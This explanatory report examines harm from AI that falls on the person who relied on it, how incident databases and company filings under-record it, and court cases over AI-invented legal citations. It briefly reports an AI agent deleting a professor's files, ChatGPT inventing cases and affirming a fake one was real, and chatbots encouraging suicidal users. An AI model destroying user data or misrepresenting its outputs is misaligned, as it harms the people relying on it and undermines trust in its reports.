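# Self-Inflicted AI Harms and Their Underrepresentation in Incident Records

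## What counts as self-inflicted AI harm, and how incidents get recorded

Self-inflicted AI harm is harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that falls mainly on the person who chose to rely on it, either by acting on its output or by letting it act for them. For example, a man was harmed when he began using a poisonous salt substitute after consulting a chatbot. People disagree about whether public records of AI harm understate such cases, and the answer depends largely on what one counts and how harms get recorded.

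Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show how self-inflicted AI harm differs from other AI harm. In an entry dated 9 November, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the loss suffered by William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was supposed to help with his work but accidentally deleted his lecture notes and syllabus. Ten days earlier, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had listed a deepfake, an AI-made image passed off as real, of the Greek singer Vasilis Papakonstantinou lying in a hospital. The image circulated widely and caused distress, and the actress Eleni Rantou publicly condemned it. This was third-party harm, because the singer was the subject of the image and did not use the system that made it.

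### Where the edges lie

The definition sets two conditions: the person chose to rely on the system, and most of the harm fell on that same person. It excludes deliberate self-injury, in which someone who already intends to harm themselves uses a chatbot as a means, because the harm does not result from trusting the system. The distinction is less clear when a person in distress turns to a chatbot for support and its answers make matters worse. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use this situation as their worked example in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, where they try to count conversations in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts and the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. These users fit the definition because they relied on the system for help. Counting them separately is still wise, since a few heavily reported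 deaths can substantially change a small total.

Self-inflicted AI harm excludes misuse against others. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides by Sean McGregor (2026), who runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, separates misuse, where somebody intends the harm, from accidents and failures, where nobody does. It puts security cases, where the AI system is itself the target, in a separate category. Most self-inflicted harms are accidents, but so are some harms to other people, such as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Harm to a user is also not self-inflicted if an attacker caused it. In October 2026, for example, the OECD monitor listed a tampered version of an AI coding extension that had installed backdoors on the machines of up to 5,000 users.

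Cases are harder to classify when the harm extends beyond the user. If a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, the lawyer may be fined and the client may lose time, money or the case. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to enter the responsible lawyer or firm as the "deployer" where the public record supports it. They use that word for anyone who selected, operated or intentionally used the system, whereas it usually means, as it does here, the company that offers a system to users. Their list of possible harmed parties in such cases names courts, clients, the other litigants and the legal system, but not the lawyer, although another passage allows editors to tag a lawyer who is central to the event. A database could therefore include many cases of fined lawyers but record few of those lawyers as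 harmed. The harms in such a case are best classified separately, with the fine and the damaged reputation as self-inflicted harm and the client's loss as third-party harm. The case as a whole is then classified by whichever harm is greater.

When an employee uses an AI tool at work, the employer may bear the entire loss. For example, a programmer might run a coding agent on a company's files, and the company pays for what the agent erases. If the company had adopted the tool, this report counts the harm as self-inflicted, because the company also chose to rely on it. If the programmer used the tool without anyone's knowledge, the company seems more like a bystander.

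A child who confides in a chatbot is its user, but "chose to rely" means less for a thirteen-year-old than for an adult. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the high-profile suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a role involve teenagers, and that the character-based chatbots popular with that age group are designed to hold attention by agreeing with the user. Children still fit the definition because the harm falls on the user, but their choice to rely on the chatbot should count for very little in judging what the company owed them.

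Some harm builds up gradually, such as the skill a person loses by handing a task to an AI system for years. It meets both conditions, but a record-keeper has no specific date to assign to it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe the same difficulty with a far more visible event, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. If a national scandal is this hard to record, one person's declining ability to write or to read a scan is unlikely to get an entry.

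"Self-inflicted" here describes where the harm fell and whose decision brought the system in. It leaves fault open, much as "single-vehicle crash" leaves open whether the driver or the brakes failed. Atherton and McGregor take a similar precaution with the word "implicated". An AI system can be implicated in a harm while responsibility is spread over developers (the companies that build the systems), deployers, institutions and users. Some readers will fairly object that "self-inflicted" suggests the victim has nobody else to blame, when a user who followed a fluent, confident and wrong answer from a product sold as an assistant may have behaved quite reasonably. Users who hear blame in the term may also become less willing to say what happened to them. "Harm to users" would be a gentler label, but it would include the victims of the tampered coding extension.

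### Three databases and what they call an incident

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three repositories that researchers commonly cite: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). The repositories differ more in how they gather entries than in what they would accept.

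The AIID began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor recalls that its makers chose the word "incident" because "accidents" and "failures" leave out intended harm and "vulnerabilities" are not events. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors group all the reports on one event under a single incident number. Those numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, but 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors apparently read an article and then pass it on, so what a hundred or so people happen to read has a large influence on what the database contains.

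An AIID incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor's guide requires editors to point to a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Editors must also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The bar for severity is low enough that a court filing somebody later corrected can qualify, though mere annoyance cannot. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is normally just a product error. Under this test, reliance is often what turns an error into an incident, so the AIID's definition does not put self-inflicted harm at a disadvantage.

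AIM uses an automated pipeline instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles as a check. An incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of a listed type: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of legal obligations that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD was still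 developing a way for the public to submit cases.

By mid-November 2026, the OECD's AIM listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AIID's total, but the two figures measure different things. AIM collects articles on an event for only four days, so later coverage can appear as a new entry. General articles about a trend can also be recorded as entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend pieces, three individual cases remained.

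*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how databases define an incident. AIAAIC's definition covers sudden crises, losses and disruptions that have caused harm or could do so, but only if the event "becomes public". Anyone may submit a case, as with the AIID. But AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires links to trusted news, research or other coverage, so a person whose loss has had no coverage cannot properly complete it. AIM doesn't state this requirement, but its reliance on news alone has almost the same effect. The AIID's editors may accept a firsthand social-media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

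### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. The harm must be detectable (detection), someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution), and a record of it must be created and survive (recording). The record must reach a person who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition (scope).

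The biases at these stages multiply. If *p*₁ is the share of cases that pass the first filter, *p*₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, then the chance that a harm of a given kind is recorded, its inclusion probability, is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆. A kind of harm that passes each filter 90 per cent of the time reaches the database in about 53 per cent of cases, while one that passes each filter half the time reaches it in under 2 per cent. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would hold about 34 cases of the first for every case of the second, even though no single filter looked especially severe. These pass rates are invented for illustration. Mengesha and colleagues give a reasoned account of where cases go missing, but they do not measure pass rates.

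The funnel implies that undramatic losses go unrecorded, whoever bears them, not that users' losses must go unrecorded more often than other people's. Mengesha and colleagues expect the recorded harms to be acute, dramatic and clearly due to AI, with vocal, English-speaking victims. A professor whose notes vanish fits that description fairly well. Their example of an unrecorded harm is a third-party one, a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Self-inflicted harm is underrepresented only if more of it is undramatic, or if users have their own reasons not to report it.

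In a hypothetical example of a mundane loss, a self-employed translator asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of a new computer from her taxable income. The chatbot wrongly says no, and she pays $600 more in tax than she owes.

The harm will probably go undetected. An underpayment might bring a letter from the tax office, but an overpayment may bring nothing, and she goes on thinking the advice was good. The chatbot's developer is no better placed to notice, since the conversation looks like any other in which a user asked something and left satisfied. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms are invisible to the companies that build and offer AI systems and come to light only if the people affected report them.

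Suppose, though, that an accountant spots the missed deduction a year later. Someone still has to connect the error to the chatbot. The accountant sees a client's mistake on a form, the kind people made long before chatbots. The translator may have forgotten where she got the idea, or may remember and feel that she should have checked it. Even if she does blame the chatbot, the case still has to be documented. She may have deleted the conversation by then, and an amended tax return will show the corrected figure but not what caused the error.

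Even if she kept the conversation, disclosure depends on her having someone to tell and a reason to bother. Once she has her refund, she has little to gain from reporting the incident, and laws that require incident reports are aimed at more serious events. If she presses the chatbot's feedback button, the report stays inside the company. A journalist would want a larger sum or a stranger story. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports the view of Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, that journalists cover only some real incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

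So she posts the conversation on social media instead, and a few dozen people read it. AIM misses the post at the capture filter because it is not news. AIAAIC asks for coverage on its form, and there is none. The AIID could accept the post, but only if a contributor sees it and thinks it is worth submitting.

Scope, the last filter, is the least likely to exclude her case. Atherton and McGregor count financial loss as harm, she acted on the answer, and without it she would probably have claimed the deduction. An editor might question whether losing 600 dollars, since refunded, is more than an ordinary inconvenience. The loss could count as harm to property under the OECD's definition. Only AIAAIC's definition would exclude her case outright, because it received no publicity.

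Even an accepted entry might show little about how often this happens. Paeth and colleagues observe that when a chatbot has millions of users, a small rate of invented answers can affect thousands of them in nearly the same way. The AIID lets editors file near-identical events as variants of a known incident, but each variant must be a separate, documented event. If ten thousand other people received the translator's wrong answer and overpaid without noticing, the database would hold one incident. A survey that estimated their combined losses without naming any of them would count as an "issue", the AIID's category for hazards and patterns not tied to an identifiable event.

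## Who public incident databases record as harmed

In public records of incidents involving generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, most of the harm falls on people who did not use the system. The best-known evidence for this comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Megan Li and six colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, though an earlier study of AI incidents found the opposite. Self-inflicted harm is a minor part of the problem if the paper's count reflects what happens in the world, but a database can badly misrepresent who gets hurt even when every entry in it is correct.

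### A count of 499 incidents

Li and colleagues pooled the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers coded each incident for the parties harmed, the type of harm and the failures behind it. They practised together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

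One classification of AI incidents sorts harmed parties by whether they interacted with the system directly and on purpose. Those who did are individual users, organisations using the system, and developers and deployers. Those who did not are individuals such as the subject of a deepfake, organisations such as a magazine that unknowingly receives AI-written stories, communities such as visual artists, and society at large. Each incident can be assigned up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every failure that applies.

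Harm to autonomy was the largest category, with 178 cases. Nearly all were impersonations (108) or losses of rights over creative work or a person's likeness (69), and in all but one case the victim was someone other than the user. Political and economic harms were next, with 106 cases, all but one of which fell on society. These two categories make up about a third of the 802 harms in the dataset. To some extent they fall on third parties by definition, since the person impersonated is usually not the user, so the overall result depends heavily on how many impersonations and political fakes the databases contain.

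Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases. Hallucination, where a system presents something false as fact, accounted for 56. Another 23 involved improper use, where people use a system for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards and don't review the output properly. These last two categories are the closest to over-reliance, and they overlap. When a lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented, Li and colleagues record both failures, because the harm required a false output and a user who did not check it. Hallucination and improper use together therefore account for at most 79 incidents, less than half the number for malicious use.

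The coding rules also affect who appears as a victim. If the reports did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. When a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, for example, the coders treated the decision as a mistake that had seriously harmed the user, though they did not know this. The rule adds a harmed user here, but it can just as easily add third parties. A fake image of a politician can count as political manipulation even if it fooled almost nobody.

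When an incident involved more than two types of harm, the coders kept only the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the harmed party. Harm to a community or a whole society will usually rank above harm to one person, so a user's loss can go uncounted even though the incident is in the dataset.

### Why another study found the opposite

In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used large language models to classify 639 incident reports about many kinds of AI. Li and colleagues report that Velázquez's team found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious. Both teams found harm to autonomy more often than any other type, so their disagreement is at least partly about who is harmed rather than which harms occur.

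*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) examines incidents involving AI systems that generate speech. It distinguishes people who are the subject of the speech, people who interact with the generator, people who suffer because of it and people whom it excludes. Li and colleagues report that most of the harms in that study, as in their own, did not affect the person interacting with the system. They conclude that generative AI and older kinds of AI harm different people.

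This explanation is partly right, but it describes a difference between two kinds of generative AI. A cloned voice is mostly useful for its effect on a listener, whereas a chatbot's advice goes to the person who asked for it. Of the 499 incidents, 219 involved text, 93 images, 76 video, 49 audio and 62 more than one kind of output. Malicious use was the most common failure for every kind of output except text, where hallucination was prevalent. Speech generators are therefore a poor guide to chatbots, and little can be learned about either chatbots or deepfake tools from a count that combines them.

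Technology cannot be the whole explanation, because another study of many kinds of AI did not find that users were the main victims. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) coded all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025. The public was harmed in 39 per cent of them, users in 35 per cent and vulnerable people in 34 per cent, with many incidents counted under more than one group. If older AI systems mainly harmed their users, users should have been harmed in a larger share of such a broad collection, though it may also contain more deepfakes than the earlier set of 639 incidents.

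The definition of "user" could account for much of the gap. Richards and colleagues count someone as a user only if the harm came from using the AI product directly. They classify people who had to deal with an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job, as "participants", and a person harmed while making a government application as a member of the "public". Yet a job applicant who answers an automated interviewer is also interacting with an AI system. A coder who asks only whether the victim interacted with the system could count all of these people as users, which would sharply raise the share of users without any change in the incidents.

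Their user category is also broader than self-inflicted harm. It includes new TikTok users whose feeds showed them false content about the war in Ukraine within an hour of signing up, though they may not have chosen to rely on the app's recommendations for anything. Other cases are closer to reliance, including many of the 41 Tesla crashes among incidents in which a large technology company both built and offered the system. Users were harmed in 76 per cent of those incidents. The overall figure of 35 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much recorded harm is self-inflicted.

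Press interest is the remaining explanation for who gets recorded as harmed. Richards and colleagues point out that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, some groups get more coverage than others, and harms that nobody has yet clearly described tend to go unreported. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also draws almost entirely on English-language articles. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The database holds seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects the interests of the few editors who submitted many of the reports.

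These interests change over time. According to TIME, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with AI systems rose, including cases of what the magazine calls "ChatGPT psychosis". A study that coded only the 2025 entries could well find more harmed users than Li and colleagues did.

All three explanations probably contribute, but their effects cannot be separated using the existing studies, which differ in technology, coding and period. Separating them would require one team to code incidents involving generative and older systems from the same database and years, with a single definition of a user, and the results would still show only whom the database records as harmed.

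### Why the recorded share cannot reveal the true one

Suppose that AI harms 10,000 users and 1,000 third parties in a year. Most of the harms to users are private and undramatic, so a database records only one in a thousand of them, compared with one in twenty of the harms to third parties. It would then list 10 harmed users and 50 harmed third parties. Users would make up 17 per cent of the recorded victims, although they were 91 per cent of all the people harmed.

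These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. Let *U* and *T* be the true numbers of harmed users and third parties, and let *p* and *q* be their inclusion probabilities, the combined result of the six filters. The ratio of users to third parties in the database is then:

(*U* × *p*) / (*T* × *q*) = (*U* / *T*) × (*p* / *q*)

A researcher who counts entries sees only the left-hand side. The researcher must also know *p* / *q* to calculate *U* / *T*, but *p* / *q* depends on the cases that never reached the database. Each row below would produce the same count of 10 users and 50 third parties.

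| Harms to users recorded | Harms to third parties recorded | True harms to users | True harms to third parties | Users' true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 200 | 5,000 | 4% |

The last row matters as much as the top one. If harmed users are more likely than third parties to get into the news, because a death linked to a chatbot makes a stronger story than a rejected loan application, the database overstates their share. The arithmetic shows that a low share of entries is weak evidence that self-inflicted harm is rare, but it does not show that such harm is underrepresented.

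The same problem affects changes in the database over time. If the true numbers stay at 10,000 harmed users and 1,000 harmed third parties, but journalists become interested in chatbots and one in a hundred harms to users enters the database, it will hold 100 users and 50 third parties. The users' share of entries rises from 17 to 67 per cent even though no more users are being harmed. The increase that TIME describes could reflect more harm, more attention from journalists or both.

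*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski for calculating the range of true values that incomplete data allow. The paper applies it to differences in harm rates between more and less automated systems, and the range widens as the unreported fraction grows. A simple version also works for shares. If a database held half of all harms and users made up 17 per cent of its entries, their true share could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the missing victims were users, to 58 per cent, if all of them were. In the opening example, the database holds 60 of 11,000 harms, so the range is about 0.1 to 99.5 per cent. When so few harms are recorded, researchers can infer almost nothing about users' true share from the count unless they know something about which cases are missing.

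More accurate coding does not solve this problem. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify AIID reports. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but warns that some sampling bias is inevitable because reporting is voluntary. Even a perfect classifier would miss the translator who overpaid her tax and never found out, because there would be no report to classify. Narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the news, such as estimates based on company data.

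### Harm without an event

Some harms have almost no chance of being included, whatever journalists choose to cover. The AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that harms that accumulate over time are therefore unlikely to appear in either.

A person who slowly loses a skill by relying on a chatbot has no date to report, and the loss would show only if somebody compared their work over several years, ideally with that of a similar person who had kept practising. Gradual financial losses can also go unreported. Someone who loses $2,000 in one afternoon might report it, but a freelancer who loses $20 to a bad answer twice a week loses about as much in a year without any single loss worth reporting.

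Li and colleagues name weakened critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation as harms of this kind, and say that these harms may fall largely on users. In their dataset, over-reliance and addiction each appear as a harm once. Li and colleagues chose not to guess at the long-term harm an incident might point to, because the technology was changing so quickly. This was a sensible way to keep the coding consistent, but it makes the two counts weak evidence of how common over-reliance and addiction are.

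A study of incidents involving minors suggests that databases can capture gradual harm if they accept more than discrete events and the harm has been publicly reported. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 such incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD's news-based monitor. They included "episodes" as well as discrete events, provided that credible reporting, such as a lawsuit, a regulator's action or investigative journalism, had made them public. Addiction or compulsive use was the most frequent type of psychological harm, with 79 cases. In 146 incidents, the main failure was over-reliance or a design that misleadingly made the system seem human.

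Harm that develops slowly can evidently enter a database once it leads to an event with a date. In one case that Jiao and colleagues work through, a fourteen-year-old spent months in a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot and then died by suicide. They code the harm as loss of life and include his dependency only as the failure that led to it. If he had become just as dependent but survived, there might well have been no entry.

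The most common harm to children in the dataset was sexualisation, with 316 cases, and many of the children had never used the system that produced the images. Jiao and colleagues warn against treating case counts as a ranking of what harms children most. They consider dependency and subtle persuasion "structurally underreported" because these harms build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event. They do not estimate how many such cases are missing.

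Their own coding also emphasizes people other than the user. They report that harm to an individual child often goes together with harm to a wider population, but this is largely because they asked coders to record one harm of each kind for every incident, and 1,329 of the 1,331 incidents have a population-level code. The figure of 146 is also uncertain, since the coders' agreement on failures was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

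### Whether users bear little risk

Li and colleagues suggest, based on their count, that people who choose to use generative AI can enjoy its benefits at relatively little risk to themselves, while non-users suffer the vast majority of the harm. They regard this as a failure of accountability, because those who accept a technology's benefits would normally have to accept its risks too. They urge policymakers to put non-users' interests first.

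The study's limits, as they describe them, undercut the claim about risk. They say the dataset is probably unrepresentative in both the scope and the frequency of harm, and that sensational or familiar subjects such as deepfake impersonation may be overreported. They also say people may hide unauthorised use of AI at work or university, so it rarely comes to light however common it is. An employee who hides their chatbot use has good reason to hide any resulting mistakes too. Gradual harms, which they think may fall mainly on users, are another gap. Most of the gaps they identify would therefore leave harm to users unrecorded.

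A count of incidents alone cannot measure risk, because risk is a rate and needs a denominator, such as the number of people using a system or the number of times they rely on it. The data on the 499 incidents include no denominators, which Srivastava and Sah list among the basic requirements for turning incident data into rates.

The conclusion could still be correct. If the 10,000 users harmed in the earlier example were spread across 100 million people, each person's yearly risk would be one in 10,000, even though users made up 91 per cent of the victims. Third parties might also suffer most of the total harm while being a minority of those harmed, because a sexual deepfake can do lasting damage to its subject, whereas many harmed users lose an hour or a few hundred dollars. Even if users were harmed more often, there would be a case for putting non-users first, because non-users neither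 chose the system nor gained from it.

The database does not show that developers can safely pay less attention to harm to users. In Li and colleagues' analysis, tests of what a model can and cannot do mainly protect the people who interact with it, and hallucination was the failure most often associated with harm to them. If the missing cases mostly involve users misled by wrong answers, making answers more reliable would prevent far more harm than the database suggests.

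### What companies disclose

Companies add little to these databases, though they could fill some of the gaps because they are not limited to what the press reports. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that neither developers nor users report enough.

US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They could match 1,901 incidents to a company that had filed both before and after the event.

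The matching acted as a filter that greatly changed the apparent pattern of harm. Malicious use made up 43 per cent of all incidents but only 8 per cent of the matched ones, largely because nearly half of the malicious cases named no company that had built or offered the system. The share of incidents about the safety and failures of AI systems rose from 13 to 30 per cent. Someone who saw only the matched incidents would conclude that malicious use is a minor problem.

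Half of the matched incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before the event or in its next filing. For over-reliance and unsafe use, the share was between 55 and 64 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Tesla discloses the risks of its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap leave the risks of their chatbots largely undisclosed. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

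The legal test for disclosure helps explain why the filings don't mention these harms. A user's lost savings or ruined files may be a disaster for that user but far too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is involved in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The filings therefore contain no direct information about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

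Even when companies disclose a relevant risk, they seldom describe it as a risk to users. The filings covered 38 incidents in the category that includes over-reliance. For 35 of them, the relevant passages said only that the company might be harmed, through lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. Similarly, Richards and colleagues found that companies rarely made official, unprompted acknowledgements after an incident, and that the statements journalists and regulators obtained from them often blamed a third party or the user.

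## Court records of filings with invented citations

People who file legal documents with citations invented by an AI system can be penalized, and courts record this kind of self-inflicted harm far better than companies or journalists do. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments. Each citation includes the details needed to look the decision up, so anyone who checks can find out in minutes if it doesn't exist.

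An invented citation in a court filing passes most of the six filters easily. The opposing lawyer gains by finding it and, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, has a professional duty to verify the law cited against their client. The filing stays in the court's records even if the user deletes the chat, and a judge who imposes a penalty usually explains it in a public ruling. None of this depends on the user reporting the error, so embarrassment cannot keep the case hidden.

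### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Mata's lawyers responded.

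Steven Schwartz, who wrote the response, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT answered that a bankruptcy would do so, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. He was seeking support for a conclusion he had already chosen, and he never asked ChatGPT whether it was correct.

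Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca read the document only for style, signed it and filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Castel called the legal analysis in one excerpt, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not genuine.

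Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he did not tell the court. He did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be penalised. Schwartz attached screenshots showing that he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and it had answered yes. On 22 June Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them send his ruling to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

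Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he could penalise the lawyers only if he found that they had acted in bad faith, and he wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would not have been enough. He based the finding on their conduct as a whole, including LoDuca's failure to read any of the cases he cited and Schwartz's silence about his failed search, rather than simply on their trust in ChatGPT. If they had admitted the mistake in March, he might not have penalised them or issued his famous ruling.

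### What Charlotin's database counts

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began collecting decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, leaves out mere allegations, apart from some decisions that he includes at his discretion.

The database listed 1,502 cases on 29 May 2026, about twice the 719 that *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reported that January. By 23 November the count had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

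The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 719 around the start of the year. He has evidently added many older cases since then, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

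Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's downloadable file on 12 October, when it listed 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, so the figures do not establish where people make the mistake most often. In the United Kingdom, a separate tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

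People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by the time of the download. Most of these lawyers probably work in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She notes that such lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little support, which makes AI tools attractive and checking their output harder.

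Many cases end without a fine. Vaquill AI found orders to pay more than $1 in only 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases, and professional sanctions in 116. The sums, which combine penalties with the other side's legal fees, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Charlotin lists a $100 penalty in Hawaii, which the court kept small because the lawyer had been candid. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to be careful, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

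Some entries may not involve AI. The database lists the tool as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 American lawyer cases and as "Unidentified" in another 145. People can also produce false citations without AI. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal in which a brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed generative AI as the system involved.

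Even allowing for such errors, the court record is much fuller than a general incident database. The AIID's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident numbers of at least 1,697 by September 2026. It is unclear how many involve court filings, but even if all did, the AIID would have over 600 fewer than Charlotin's database. The true gap is probably much wider, since hallucination and improper use of every kind accounted for at most 79 of Li and colleagues' 499 incidents. The first fine against a lawyer for invented citations made international news, but as such fines become common, even local papers may not report them.

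### Who bears the loss

An invented citation can harm several people. Castel noted in his ruling that the opponent spends time and money exposing it, the court loses time it needs for other cases, and the client may miss out on arguments based on real precedents. In *Mata*, the lawyers probably suffered most. They paid the penalty and received a great deal of bad publicity, while Avianca's lawyers did not ask for their costs and Mata lost his claim because he had sued too late. If the lawyers did suffer most, the case as a whole counts as self-inflicted harm.

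In other cases, the client bears most of the harm. In *Mahala Association v. Clalit*, an Israeli case from May 2025, a lawyer relied on an AI legal database that produced false references. The court struck out the proposed class action, partly because of other procedural abuses, and ordered the association to pay a total of 40,000 shekels to the four organisations it had sued. The lawyer had to pay only 10,000. Unless the association had agreed to use the tool, this was mostly third-party harm.

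A Utah appeals court shifted the loss back to the lawyers in *Garner v. Kadince*, decided the same month. An unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT, and the lawyers said they had not known. The court ordered them to refund the client's fees for the defective petition, pay the opponents' legal fees and give $1,000 to charity. The lawyers had failed to check the petition, but it was the clerk who chose to use ChatGPT, so a penalty against a lawyer is not always a self-inflicted harm.

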